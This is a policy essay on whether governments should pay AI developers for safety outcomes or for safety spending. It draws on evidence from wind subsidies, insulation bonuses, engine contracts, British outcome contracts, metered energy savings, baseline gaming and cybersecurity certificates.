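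To set that payment, the government has to know the developer's costs. If they were twice as high, reaching the pass mark would cost 0.5, so the developer would turn the offer down and do nothing. The bonus per point would still produce real safety effort of 0.25. A pass mark affects only developers near it. If three developers score 40, 78 and 95 and the pass mark is 80, the developer at 78 has a strong reason to improve. The one at 40 may not bother, and the one at 95 gets paid without doing anything new.

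Payment per point reaches all three developers. But if it starts from zero, the government pays for 213 points they already had. Paying only for improvement avoids this if the government can set a reliable baseline.

Gibbons describes a result by the economist James Mirrlees in which an all-or-nothing payment works almost perfectly. The principal sets a low threshold and a harsh penalty for missing it, so an agent who works properly almost always gets paid. The result assumes the agent acts only once. When work continues through the year, an agent who has passed the threshold has no reason to keep trying. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying early for services, at some cost to the company. The credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation,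 which requires safety spending to rise each year, could similarly encourage developers to move invoices between years.

A developer just below a pass mark may also gamble. At 78, it could choose a less predictable test that was equally likely to add or subtract 5 points. This would give it a 50 percent chance of passing without making its system any safer. With payment per point, the gamble would not change its expected income. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) shows that when an agent can add this kind of noise for free, payment in proportion to output is best, as long as the agent doesn't mind risk and the principal can't impose large losses on it. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) finds that for fund managers who choose how risky a portfolio to hold, the best contract under general conditions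 is instead a fixed bonus for returns above a threshold. Which contract is better may therefore depend on how freely a developer can make its test results more variable, for example by deciding which version of a model to submit.

Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter (2016), in *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing*, find that a payer especially worried about very bad outcomes, such as a food safety regulator, should offer roughly concave rewards, meaning that each further improvement earns less than the one before. Such a payer therefore has a reason to avoid both a single pass mark and a constant rate. For AI, that would mean paying more to bring a careless developer up to a basic standard than to make a careful one slightly better.

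Paying for each improvement makes sense when each one reduces harm on its own, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice less often. It works less well for protecting model weights from theft, because a thief needs only one open route. A single payment for closing every route a given class of attacker could use would match the benefit better than a payment for each route.

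## Has paying for results worked better where the two were compared?

In theory, outcome payments do best when the payer can measure the right thing and the provider can't easily game it. Testing this requires a case where similar providers did similar work, some paid for results and others for spending. Such cases are rare, and none of those below involves AI. The closest match is US wind power, where for four years developers could choose either kind of payment.

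### Wind farms

Congress has long subsidized wind power with an outcome payment, a tax credit for every megawatt-hour a farm sells in its first ten years. The credit was worth $23 per megawatt-hour by 2014. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, Congress offered developers an input payment as an alternative, a cash grant of 30 percent of their investment cost. *Investment versus Output Subsidies* (Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney, 2022) compared how much electricity farms produced under each subsidy.

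A simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of the credit, because developers with windy sites expected to sell a lot of power and so tended to choose it. Developers with high costs and weaker sites tended to choose the grant. Aldy and colleagues used wind speeds and turbine designs to calculate what each farm could have produced. The table gives potential and actual output as a percentage of what the turbines would produce if they ran at full power all year.

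| Wind farms | Potential output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| Opened 2009–2012, took the credit | 39.6 | 36.8 |
| Opened 2009–2012, took the grant | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| Opened 2008, only the credit available | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| Opened 2009, either available | 37.2 | 31.9 |

The first two rows differ by 6 points in actual output, but most of that gap came from differences in the sites' potential. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because developers had planned the 2009 farms with the credit in mind. Developers order turbines up to two years before construction starts, and officials first discussed the grant only in January 2009. Congress made it available to any farm that opened on or after January 1 of that year. The 2008 and 2009 farms had almost the same potential, yet the 2009 farms produced 2.6 points less.

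Only 51 of the 77 farms that opened in 2009 took the grant. If the grant caused the whole drop, those farms lost an average of about 4 points (2.6 divided by two-thirds). After adjusting for differences such as farm size, ownership and wind conditions, Aldy and colleagues estimated the loss at 2.9 points, or about 10 percent of output. They also matched farms that opened after the change with similar farms that opened before it, and estimated a loss of 12 percent. The two methods rely on different assumptions, so their agreement makes the result more convincing.

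The credit increased output in two ways. It raised what an average farm earned from an extra megawatt-hour by about 40 percent, so owners had more reason to maintain turbines and repair them quickly. It also encouraged farms to keep running when electricity was so plentiful that its price fell below zero, because a farm earning $23 per megawatt-hour could pay to have its power taken and still make money. Farms with no reward for output would switch off at such times. Aldy and colleagues estimate that the second effect explains between one-third and two-thirds of the difference.

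They argue that the extra power was still worth having, because it usually replaced power from plants whose pollution cost society more than the credit. But in Spain, where wind supplied a much larger share of electricity, a study they cite found that moving existing farms from payments for output to payments for capacity was better for society, because farms stopped producing power on very windy days when the grid could make little use of it.

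Aldy and colleagues calculate that a credit could have bought the same amount of wind power as the grant for 29 percent less public money. Their estimate depends partly on how many farms were built only because of the grant. Some developers may have needed cash, because more than half of the financial firms that helped developers use their tax credits left the market during the crisis. Of 211 grant recipients, only 6 appeared profitable with the grant but not with the credit, and another 29 appeared unprofitable with either. The grant reduced total output by 25 million megawatt-hours over the farms' lifetimes if developers would have built those 29 without it, but increased total output by 14 percent if they would have abandoned all 29.

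Aldy and colleagues find the first assumption more plausible, because developers finished about the same share of planned farms as before. But without the grant, that share might have fallen during the crisis. The credit's advantage is therefore better established for farms that developers would have built anyway than for farms whose developers were short of money. An AI start-up that can't afford to build a safeguard before being paid for it may also need a grant.

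### Home insulation

*Incentive-Based Pay and Building Decarbonization* (Christensen, Francisco and Myers, 2025) reports a randomized trial within a public program in Illinois that insulates and seals the homes of low-income families. The program normally pays contractors a preset amount for sealing air leaks. An auditor first measures how leaky the home is by placing a large fan in an outside doorway and drawing air out until the pressure indoors is 50 pascals lower than outdoors. The result, called CFM50, is the number of cubic feet of air per minute that the fan must move to maintain that pressure difference. A formula then turns this reading into a target for the contractor.

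After the audit, software randomly assigned each job a bonus of $0, $0.40 or $1.00 for every unit of CFM50 removed beyond the target. If the target was a reduction of 1,200 and the contractor achieved 1,400, the higher bonus paid $200. The auditor didn't know which jobs would carry a bonus, so he or she couldn't set easier targets for them.

Contractors on jobs without a bonus reduced leakage by 1,563 CFM50 on average. Bonuses increased that reduction by 89 CFM50, or about 6 percent. But they increased the natural gas savings from the work by 24 percent, though with a wide margin of error, roughly 9 to 37 percent. Christensen and colleagues suggest that contractors may also have done a better job on insulation, which saves more energy than its effect on leakage would imply, or supervised their crews more closely.

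The bonus depended on an air leakage test, not on the family's gas use. This worked because the two are closely linked. Warm air escapes through leaks, and leakier homes used more gas before the work began. The test result was also available as soon as the contractor finished, whereas programs that pay for metered savings have to wait for the bills and adjust for changes in the weather.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that contractors might have neglected work that didn't earn a bonus, such as furnace repairs. Inspectors called contractors back for serious faults in this kind of work on 5.3 percent of jobs without bonuses. The rate was an estimated 1.7 percentage points higher on jobs with bonuses, a difference that could easily be chance. Christensen and colleagues found no evidence of neglect, but their data can't rule out that bonuses almost doubled these callbacks. Inspectors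 also kept enforcing minimum standards on every task, and contractors had to fix faults at their own expense, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened without those inspections.

The smaller bonus produced almost 90 percent of the larger one's extra gas savings and cost $114 per home on average, compared with $283. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the best bonus was probably close to $0.40 and no higher. Among contractors who had saved the most gas the year before, the bonuses increased the amount of leakage removed more than twice as much as they did among the others. A fixed target gives such contractors no reason to exceed it when a house is easy to seal.

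All contractors in the trial still received their normal pay, so it tested adding a payment for results to a payment for work. It did not test replacing one with the other, as a government would do if it cut a developer's research grant to fund a bonus for test results.

### Aircraft engines

Under a traditional maintenance contract, an airline pays for parts and labor each time an engine needs repair, so the manufacturer earns more when engines fail. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays for each hour its aircraft fly and the manufacturer covers the repairs. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compared the two using five years of Rolls-Royce records on 305 engines belonging to 48 customers. Each engine had been removed from its aircraft at least once for an unplanned repair.

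Engines on performance contracts flew an average of 6,575 hours between unplanned removals, compared with 6,016 hours for the others. After adjusting for the engine's age, model and other characteristics, the difference shrank to a negligible 30 hours. But airlines had chosen their own contracts, and those that use their engines hard have more to gain from a contract that covers repairs, so this comparison could understate the contracts' effect. When Guajardo and colleagues modelled this choice, they estimated that performance contracts made engines 25 to 40 percent more reliable. Engines on these contracts also had more scheduled maintenance, which explains part of the improvement.

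So letting participants choose hid the benefit of paying for results here but exaggerated it in the wind industry. A voluntary payment for certified AI safety would probably attract developers that were already careful. A government that compared them with other developers could credit the payment with safety that it hadn't caused.

The engine study is weaker evidence than the wind study because its whole estimated benefit comes from the correction for airlines' choices, which relies on an assumption about how their unobserved differences are distributed. In the wind study, Aldy and colleagues could instead use an unexpected change in the law. The traditional engine contract also paid more when engines failed, so some of the benefit may have come from ending that incentive. A tax credit for safety research doesn't pay a developer more when its model causes harm, so replacing it with an outcome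 payment might achieve less.

The evidence from military maintenance is mixed. Guajardo and colleagues cite a survey that asked people in the aerospace industry whether they had evidence that performance contracts improved results or lowered costs. Thirty-three percent said yes, 36 percent said no and the rest said it was too early to tell.

### Disappointments in British public services

The National Audit Office's *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015) identified 52 British government schemes that paid at least partly for outcomes, with total budgets of at least £15 billion. Only a few had measured their results against a baseline.

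The largest single contract program it examined in detail, the Work Programme, paid companies and charities to get long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. It did about as well as earlier programs and cost 2 percent less. This is a weak test of outcome payments, because one of those earlier programs had already made 60 percent of its payments for outcomes. Officials expected 28 percent of participants to find work without help and 36 percent with the program. They had overestimated how many would find work without help, and by December 2012 every provider was falling short of its minimum target. People who were harder to help also did worse than officials had expected, even though providers earned more for finding them jobs.

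Some providers responded to the payments by doing less. The Troubled Families program paid local authorities partly for enrolling families with several problems, such as truancy and unemployment, and partly for improving their lives. In a 2013 survey, 42 of 81 authorities reported investing only as much as they needed to earn the enrolment fees. Other providers refused the risk. When the Ministry of Justice sought bids for a pilot at Leeds prison that would pay for reducing reoffending, five of the six potential bidders dropped out.

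The ministry extended outcome payments across the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community, before it had the full results of its earlier pilots. From 2015, 21 regional companies could together earn up to a projected £567 million for reducing reoffending, or 18 percent of their total payments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into changes to Community Rehabilitation Company contracts*.

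The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) reported that the share of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2011 and March 2017, but those who did reoffend committed 22 percent more offences each. If 500 of 1,000 offenders had originally committed four further offences each, these changes would mean 475 committing nearly five each, raising the total from 2,000 to about 2,300. A payment based only on the share who reoffended would have rewarded the companies despite this increase.

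These figures begin four years before the companies took over and have no comparison group, so they can't show that the contracts caused either change. Only 6 of the 21 companies achieved statistically significant reductions in the share of people reoffending across all their groups of offenders. The ministry decided to end the contracts 14 months early because services were poor. It had wanted companies to experiment but was unwilling to accept the risks, according to Global Government Forum's *UK watchdog highlights failure of innovation-focused probation contracts*.

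### Hospital bonuses

A larger comparison comes from a US trial program for hospitals, the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid bonuses to hospitals that scored well on quality measures, most of which recorded whether staff had followed recommended care, such as giving aspirin after a heart attack. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha, Joynt and colleagues, 2012) compared 252 participating hospitals with 3,363 that published their scores but couldn't earn the bonuses.

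At the start, about 12.3 percent of patients in the participating hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 12.4 percent elsewhere. Six years later the rates were 11.8 and 11.7 percent. The bonuses made no detectable difference even for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where death rates counted towards the score. The bonuses were only 1 or 2 percent of Medicare's payments for the relevant patients, so larger ones might have done more. But the smaller insulation bonus added only about 1 percent to the cost of a job and still saved gas, which suggests that size was not the only problem.

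### What separated the successes from the failures

Insulation contractors knew how to seal leaks and wind farm operators knew how to service turbines. Paying for results gave them a reason to do more of this work. Nobody had an equally dependable way to stop people from reoffending. British ministers hoped outcome payments would encourage providers to find one, but some providers told the National Audit Office that the payments were better suited to problems with known solutions.

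Outcome payments could encourage AI developers to apply existing safety methods more thoroughly. Engineers already know how to restrict which staff can copy model weights and how to block many known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. But nobody has a dependable method for ensuring that a highly capable model has no harmful hidden goals. Grants are likely to work better for that research, because a developer paid only for success would have to fund the work itself with little idea of whether it would ever be paid.

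The successful programs also paid for something close to what the payer wanted. The purpose of the wind subsidy was electricity, and airlines buy engines to fly. Air leakage was one step removed from energy use, but leaks let heat escape, and the researchers could check the effect against gas bills from more than a thousand homes. AI safety tests don't yet have this kind of evidence behind them. A payer can count how many jailbreaks a model resists but has no comparable records showing how much real harm falls when that count improves.

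Providers in the successful programs had a lot of control over the result and didn't have to wait long for it. A wind farm's output depends on the weather, but its owner sees the effect of a repair within days. Whether someone reoffends depends on housing, work, family and policing, and may not be known for a year or more. AI developers can't control whether anyone attacks them, so a payment for fewer incidents would in this respect resemble the probation contracts. A payment for tested safeguards would resemble the insulation bonus.

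Minimum standards protected the work that didn't earn extra money. Illinois inspectors checked every task, and US aviation rules required scheduled engine maintenance under either type of contract. Most AI developers face no comparable inspection of all their safety work. If a government paid them only for resistance to jailbreaks, the Illinois trial would be weak evidence that they would keep up their other precautions.

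Aldy and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to research and development subsidies. The evidence for outcome payments is strongest for routine work that people already know how to do and can test cheaply. In AI, such work includes some security controls and defenses against known misuse, but not the open research problems that worry many safety researchers most.

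## How do energy programs measure savings, and where do baselines fail?

Anyone who pays for energy savings has to estimate what a home would have used without the work, called the baseline, and subtract what it did use, because a meter records only actual use. The Illinois weatherization trial avoided this estimate by paying contractors for passing air leakage tests. Since a 2015 law, California has tried to pay for savings measured from meter data, using a method its regulators call normalized metered energy consumption. Evaluators have checked the results, which show how accurate a baseline is when payments depend on it.

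### From a meter reading to a payment

Suppose a home used 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in the year before contractors insulated it and 9,000 in the year after. The drop is 1,000 kWh, but a metered program would credit the insulation with less than half of that:

1. The program collects the home's electricity records for the 12 months before the work.
2. It fits a statistical model to those records, to estimate how the home's use changes with the weather. Models for businesses may also include the day of the week or a school calendar.
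3. It feeds the model the weather from the year after the work. That year was milder, so the model predicts that the home would have used 9,600 kWh without the insulation.
4. It subtracts the 9,000 kWh on the meter, which leaves 600.
5. It makes the same kind of forecast for similar homes that had no work done. They used 2 percent less than forecast, perhaps because electricity prices rose. The program assumes this home would have done the same and lowers its baseline to 98 percent of 9,600, or 9,408. The saving is now 408 kWh.
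6. It pays for 408 kWh.

Programs that compare projects from different years adjust the energy use measured before and after each project to a typical year's weather, which is why the method is called "normalized".

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Launching a Measured Pathway Home Efficiency Rebates Program* (2025) explains how states can turn such a figure into a federal rebate. For most households, a state sets the rate per kWh by dividing $2,000 by 20 percent of the average home's annual use. For low-income households, it divides $4,000 instead. If the average home uses 20,000 kWh, the rates are 50 cents and $1 per kWh. At 50 cents, the home above would earn $204, compared with $500 if the state paid for the drop on the meter. But the rebate requires savings of 15 percent and this home saved about 4 percent, so it could earn the money only as part of a portfolio of homes that reached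 15 percent overall.

### What California's evaluators found

A program's realization rate is the savings that a later evaluation confirms, divided by the savings first claimed. *On their best performance* reports this rate for four metered programs run by Pacific Gas and Electric, a large California utility. Torok, Rudolph and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for the state's utility regulator and for DNV, a company that evaluates energy programs.

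| Program, 2021 | Claimed (million kWh) | Utility's recalculation | Evaluators' estimate | Evaluators' estimate as share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeIntel: online audits and advice for households | 1.99 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 59% |
| Comfortable Home Rebates: retrofits and equipment upkeep | 3.20 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 43% |
| Home Energy Rewards: energy-saving kits and small devices | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 16% |
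| On-Bill Financing: loans for business upgrades | 10.21 | 13.77 | 8.60 | 84% |

The utility filed the claims in the first column after a full year of meter readings, so they were not forecasts. It then updated its data and replaced its measurement method. Its estimates for the three residential programs fell by 41 to 84 percent, and the evaluators largely agreed with the new figures. A payer that had relied on the original claims would have paid for six times the savings that the new method found in the Home Energy Rewards program.

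Despite the low rates, HomeIntel and Comfortable Home Rebates each cut electricity use by about 7 percent per home. Comparable conventional programs, which installed equipment directly in homes, had saved less than 1 percent. Paying for metered savings may therefore have bought larger reductions, even though the claimed savings were much too high. Home Energy Rewards saved about 1 percent, with a margin of error larger than the saving. It had planned to send contractors into homes but switched to small devices when the COVID pandemic began.

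In the business program, the result depended on two customers. The utility's recalculation excluded them and came to 135 percent of the original claim. When the evaluators put them back, the estimate fell to 84 percent, a difference of more than 5 million kWh in a program with about 390 sites. One unusual household barely affects an average across thousands of homes, but one large business can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Whoever chooses which sites to exclude can therefore determine whether a program looks successful. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Rulebook for Programs and Projects Based on Normalized Metered Energy Consumption* (2025) requires programs that measure many customers together to settle their methods and software before they start.

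California also has metered projects at single large sites, such as university buildings and refrigerated warehouses, each with its own model. Evaluators confirmed 70.9 percent of the savings claimed for 47 of these projects, compared with 59 percent for conventional custom projects in 2020 and 2021. Clerical errors explain part of the shortfall. Evaluators confirmed 27.7 percent of Southern California Edison's claimed savings because the company had counted some savings twice, although its projects saved slightly more than predicted in the project documents. Statewide, evaluators confirmed 81.2 percent of the savings predicted in project documents.

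That comparison is only mild evidence for metering, because customers weren't randomly assigned to a method. Two customers also accounted for 65 percent of the metered projects in the pool that evaluators first examined.

### The vendor's account and a bad year

Recurve, which supplies software for many of these programs, describes them much more favorably. St. John, in *California sees success tying energy efficiency rebates to real results*, reports that Recurve analyzed its commercial programs and found that each megawatt-hour saved was worth twice as much to the grid as in the state's other commercial efficiency programs. Recurve measured this value as total system benefit, which gives more weight to savings when electricity is expensive and polluting.

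Recurve's *Measured Efficiency Makes the IRA HOMES Act Easy* also reports realization rates of 100 percent or more for Comfortable Home Rebates. The evaluators calculated 43 percent for 2021. The two figures may cover different years or compare the savings with different targets.

Recurve's chief executive, Matt Golden, argues that annual electricity use is the wrong measure. In California's hot Central Valley, contractors replaced old air conditioners and gas furnaces with heat pumps, which both heat and cool. Homes then used less electricity on summer afternoons, when the grid is under most strain, but more in winter, so their annual total could rise. This is a good argument for basing payment on something else, but it can't explain the 43 percent, because that figure compares kWh claimed with kWh confirmed.

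MCE (2026), a public electricity supplier in the San Francisco Bay Area, launched a program using Recurve's design in 2021. MCE says the program saved a lot of energy cost-effectively in earlier years. In 2025, its first full year under a new contractor, the program completed 21 projects and recorded a total system benefit of only $81,021. MCE had claimed the full forecast savings from earlier projects when they were installed. When a year of meter readings showed much smaller savings, it had to file negative claims to cancel the difference. Largely because of this program, MCE's efficiency portfolio produced $2 million in benefits against a target of $23.75 million.

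Metering exposed a problem with savings that a conventional program would have kept counting, but MCE learned of it a year after the work. Part of its remedy is to pay more for projects with higher projected cost-effectiveness, which would again tie more of the money to forecasts.

### Oregon's pilot

Energy Trust of Oregon, a nonprofit that funds efficiency work, ran a smaller pilot from April 2019 to December 2020. Customers received the usual fixed rebates. Three contractors could also earn a bonus if meter readings showed that their projects had saved more energy than the preset estimates on which those rebates were based. Apex Analytics' *Energy Trust of Oregon Residential Pay for Performance Pilot Evaluation Report* (2021) explains why the pilot ended a year early.

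Energy Trust first had difficulty finding usable records. It disqualified 56 percent of the projects in the heating and cooling contractor's first portfolio and 39 percent of those in the whole-house contractor's. Many people renovate just after moving in, when the earlier bills belong to a previous resident who never agreed to share them. The pilot also relied on monthly readings, so one missing reading could cast doubt on two months of data and rule out the project.

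Contractors then had to wait at least 18 months from their first installations to learn what they had earned. They didn't change what they sold or whom they sold it to. One told the evaluators that the link between performance and pay was too "nebulous" to be motivating. The pilot ended as the first bonus period finished, so it can't show whether contractors would have responded after being paid.

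Measured electricity savings also fell short of the preset estimates, mainly because of ductless heat pumps. Nine of the 19 homes that installed them in one portfolio used more electricity afterwards. Some probably had no air conditioning before, and others may have stopped heating with wood. The preset estimate assumed that some of these households would otherwise have bought an air conditioner, but the meter-based baseline used only their past consumption. A heat pump could therefore use less energy than the air conditioner a household would have bought and still count as a failure against the meter-based baseline.

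### Changes that have nothing to do with the program

Past energy use is a poor baseline whenever something other than the efficiency upgrade changes. A family might buy an electric car, or a shop might close for a month. Evaluators call these non-routine events, and COVID was a large one. An office that installed efficient lighting in early 2020 would have shown large savings that spring because the building was empty.

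Programs that measured thousands of customers together could partly correct for the pandemic, since their comparison customers lived through the same lockdowns. Single large sites had no comparison group, so some added occupancy to their models, based on door-card swipes or computer logins, and others waited for normal conditions to return before measuring. Torok and colleagues thought the resulting estimates looked reasonable but admitted they were hard to dispute either way, and didn't think that much uncertainty would be acceptable in the long run.

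Smaller changes are harder to catch. If a business shuts down a machine while contractors are installing new lights, meter data alone can't separate the two effects. California's rules require applicants to report any such change, and the California Public Utilities Commission says that if they don't, the project's entire claim will be rejected. This gives an honest business a strong reason to keep careful records, but a dishonest one might still take the risk because the same rules describe an unreported change as undetectable.

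The rules are also meant to keep savings large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Single-site projects should aim to save at least 10 percent of annual use, and the margin of error may be no more than half the saving. If a building is expected to save 10 percent, its model must be accurate to within 5 percent of the building's use.

### Upgrades that would have happened anyway

A weather model and a group of comparison homes can show that a new air conditioner reduced a home's energy use, but not that the owner bought it because of the subsidy. Suppose an old unit uses 5,000 kWh a year, the least efficient new unit the law allows uses 4,000, and the subsidized unit uses 3,600. If the owner would have kept repairing the old unit for years, the subsidy saves 1,400 kWh a year. If the old unit had broken down and the owner would have replaced it with the least efficient legal one, the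 subsidy saves only 400.

Comparison homes don't solve this problem, because few of them will need a new air conditioner that year, while every home in the program might.

California used to give most projects credit only for savings beyond the legal minimum, which would be 400 kWh in this example. Critics argued that this gave owners no reason to replace old equipment that they could keep repairing. In 2015, legislators responded by letting programs count savings from the equipment's existing condition, which would be the full 1,400 kWh. The state's regulators described a tradeoff between the risk of failing to fund useful projects under the old rule and the risk of paying for projects that would have gone ahead without the money under the new one.

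Torok and colleagues judged that roughly half of the single-site metered projects had probably replaced equipment that owners would otherwise have kept, but the evidence was weaker for the other half. The 2025 rules require programs to test whether the old equipment still works. If the owner was replacing it anyway, the program must subtract the savings that the law would have required.

### Baselines that participants can raise

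The errors so far could all be honest. A participant that controls its own baseline can also raise it on purpose.

In demand response programs, grid operators pay large customers to use less electricity than normal when supplies are tight. They often measure the reduction against a baseline taken from the customer's recent use. A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, usually ran its own generator. According to enforcement staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the mill cut back the generator in 2007 while New England's grid operator was recording the mill's baseline, so it bought far more power than usual. The mill then went back to running the generator as usual and collected payments for the apparent reduction. In 2013, the mill's owner agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return $2.8 million to settle the case.

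Carbon markets created a similar incentive on a larger scale. Factories that make the refrigerant HFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas with thousands of times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, they could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23. The credits could be worth far more than the destruction cost, so a factory could profit by producing extra waste gas and then destroying it. The researchers Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that all the Russian projects of this type raised their output of waste gas to record levels once extra gas earned extra credits. The factories did destroy the gas, but much of it would not have existed without the payment.

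A home efficiency program is harder to cheat in this way. Its baseline comes from a year of past bills, so a household would have to waste electricity for months before applying.

Whoever calculates the savings can inflate them without tampering with the meter. Independent evaluators did most of the calculations in conventional programs, but in metered programs the utility or contractor does them and earns money or credit from a high result. In some of California's single-site projects, utilities ignored problems that reviewers had pointed out. They overlooked a generator at one site and used the wrong lifetimes for some equipment, which inflated the savings.

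Equipment lifetimes matter because programs meter savings only for the first year. If a program credits new equipment with 15 years of savings, the last 14 are estimates.

### Who waits for the money?

States can choose between two methods for the federal home efficiency rebate. Under the modeled option, a contractor uses software to predict the savings, and the state pays based on that prediction. Under the measured option, the state cannot release the federal money until it has verified the savings, typically 12 to 15 months after the work. Somebody else has to pay the contractor in the meantime and accept the loss if the savings don't appear. The U.S. Department of Energy expects that party to be a program manager, a lender or an aggregator (a company that bundles many homes).

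Other programs shorten the wait by making less of the payment depend on results. A network of three counties on California's central coast pays about half of its forecast incentives up front, according to St. John. MCE fixes 80 percent of its residential incentive in advance and leaves 20 percent as a bonus for the aggregator. California's rules for programs that measure many customers together allow early payments if metered savings determine at least half of the total and the program corrects the amount after a year.

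Wisconsin was one of the first states to launch the federal rebates, and it chose the modeled option. By December 2025 it had paid $2.37 million to 933 households. *Early Insights from the Nation's First Home Energy Rebates Evaluation*, by Hicks, Krueger and colleagues, found that participants were highly satisfied. The evaluation reviewed a sample of 28 computer models to assess savings but didn't compare their predictions with meter readings, so it can't show how much energy the homes saved. All 13 contractors interviewed found it difficult to model savings large enough for the higher rebate, and 8 had to learn new software. The measured option would have avoided the modeling but delayed payment.

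The California Energy Commission (2025) assigned 60 percent of a $290 million federal award to modeled savings and 40 percent to a new metered program, but in August 2025 it still had no date for choosing a company to run the metered part. Three years after Congress created the option to pay for measured savings, California, the state with the most experience of metering, had therefore paid for none. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Home Energy Rebates Program Notice 26-1* has changed the rules for the rebates, and states that haven't launched their programs must meet the new requirements first.

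### What could serve as a baseline for AI safeguards?

Energy programs have millions of meters, years of records and a good understanding of how weather affects consumption, but their baselines were still wrong often enough to change who deserved to be paid. A government that paid for improvements in AI safety would have much less data and understanding to base its baselines on.

Comparison groups would be the first part of the energy programs' method to fail in AI. Energy Trust required at least 65 projects in each portfolio and matched every home with six others. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and they watch each other closely. If one developer published a new defense and its rivals copied it, a comparison with those rivals would make the defense look worthless. With so few companies, results could also swing even more than the Californian business program's did when evaluators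 added two sites.

A developer's own past is no easier to use as a baseline, because the developer may replace its main model before anyone can collect a year of data on the old one. The new model could be more dangerous because it is more capable, or safer for reasons unrelated to the payment. Attackers also find new methods, which affect a safeguard's results much as a cold winter affects a heating bill. California doesn't allow metered baselines for new buildings, which have no previous operation to compare with, and uses the building code instead. A newly released model also has no operating history, so a written minimum standard may be a better baseline than the previous model.

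AI has an advantage over buildings because a developer can run two copies of a model against the same attacks, one with a safeguard and one without. Nobody can run the same house through the same winter with and without insulation. If 40 percent of attacks succeed against the unprotected copy and 10 percent against the protected one, the safeguard stops 30 of every 100 attacks. This comparison removes the effects of new attack methods and of changes between models. An outside tester would need to choose the unprotected copy, because a developer paid for the difference could submit an unusually weak one, as the Rumford mill turned down its generator.

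However, that test can't show additionality, because the developer might have installed the safeguard without the payment, or the law may soon require it. In Illinois, for example, paying developers to be audited would mostly reward them for complying with the new audit law.

When an owner replaces equipment early, California's conventional programs count the full saving until the date when the owner would have replaced it anyway, and after that only the saving beyond the legal minimum. A government could treat safeguards the same way. Suppose a law will require developers to hold successful attacks to 15 percent from next January, and a developer cuts its rate from 40 percent to 10 percent a year early. It would earn credit for all 30 points during that year and for only 5 points afterwards. This would reward the developer for acting early without paying it indefinitely to obey the law.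 But it works only if officials can predict when the law will take effect, and if the developer wouldn't have acted early anyway.

A simpler option is to compare each developer with its own results the year before. Americans for Responsible Innovation would use a similar comparison, based on the previous year's spending, to decide who qualifies for its tax credit. Comparing test results this way rewards developers for starting low. Suppose the government pays $1 million for each percentage point by which a developer raises the share of attacks it blocks. One developer improves from 85 to 90 percent and earns $5 million. Another improves from 40 to 90 percent and earns $50 million, although its customers are no safer than the first developer's and were in more danger the year before. A developer that expected such a program would have a reason to put off improvements until officials had recorded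 its baseline.

The baseline also resets every year. If the second developer released a new model that blocked only 60 percent of attacks, it would earn nothing that year, but it could collect another $30 million by returning to 90 percent the next year. The government could prevent this by paying only for scores above a developer's previous best. The careless developer would still earn ten times as much as the careful one for reaching the same score. Paying them equally would require a single baseline. If that baseline were 40 percent, $45 million of the careful developer's $50 million would pay for protection it already had.

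## Do security certificates predict fewer breaches?

Paying for certificates avoids some of the baseline problems that energy programs have, because a developer qualifies by meeting a written standard, regardless of what it did the year before. But the public benefits only if certified organizations then suffer less harm. Cybersecurity is a good place to check this, since thousands of companies hold security certificates and criminals attack them every day.

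Certified companies might have fewer breaches because careful companies apply for certificates, or because getting certified makes companies more careful. A customer choosing a supplier may not care which explanation is right, but a government paying for certificates should. The government also needs certificates to keep predicting fewer breaches once companies can earn money by holding them.

### Where the 92 percent figure comes from

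The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organizations against common internet attacks. The standard has five parts: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. An outside assessor reviews the applicant's answers to a questionnaire. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an independent test of the applicant's systems. The basic certificate lasts a year and costs between £320 and £600 plus tax, according to *How do you become cyber certified?* (2025), a guide from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

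In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said organizations certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim, and presented this as proof that the scheme improves security. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that certified organizations receive. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, names the insurer as AIG on its *Cyber Liability Insurance* page.

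Anne W's post doesn't give the number of policies or claims behind the percentage. A year later, the government's technology department, DSIT, repeated the percentage in its *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), with a footnote citing counts of certificates and the scheme's own web page. Without the number of policies and claims, outsiders can't tell how precise the percentage is.

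The reported reduction in claims has changed a lot. NCSC (2022) put it at 60 percent for small and medium-sized firms, and the agency's 2023 review put it at 80 percent. The scheme may have become more effective, but the same jumps could occur because there are few claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certified companies and 1,000 uncertified ones. If one certified company and 12 uncertified ones make claims, the reduction is 92 percent. One more claim from a certified company would lower it to 83 percent.

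The comparison group matters as much as the number of claims. The *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting, cites the 80 percent figure from the NCSC's 2023 review. It reports that the review compared certified organizations with uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy. This is better than comparing them with all British companies, because both groups had similar cover.

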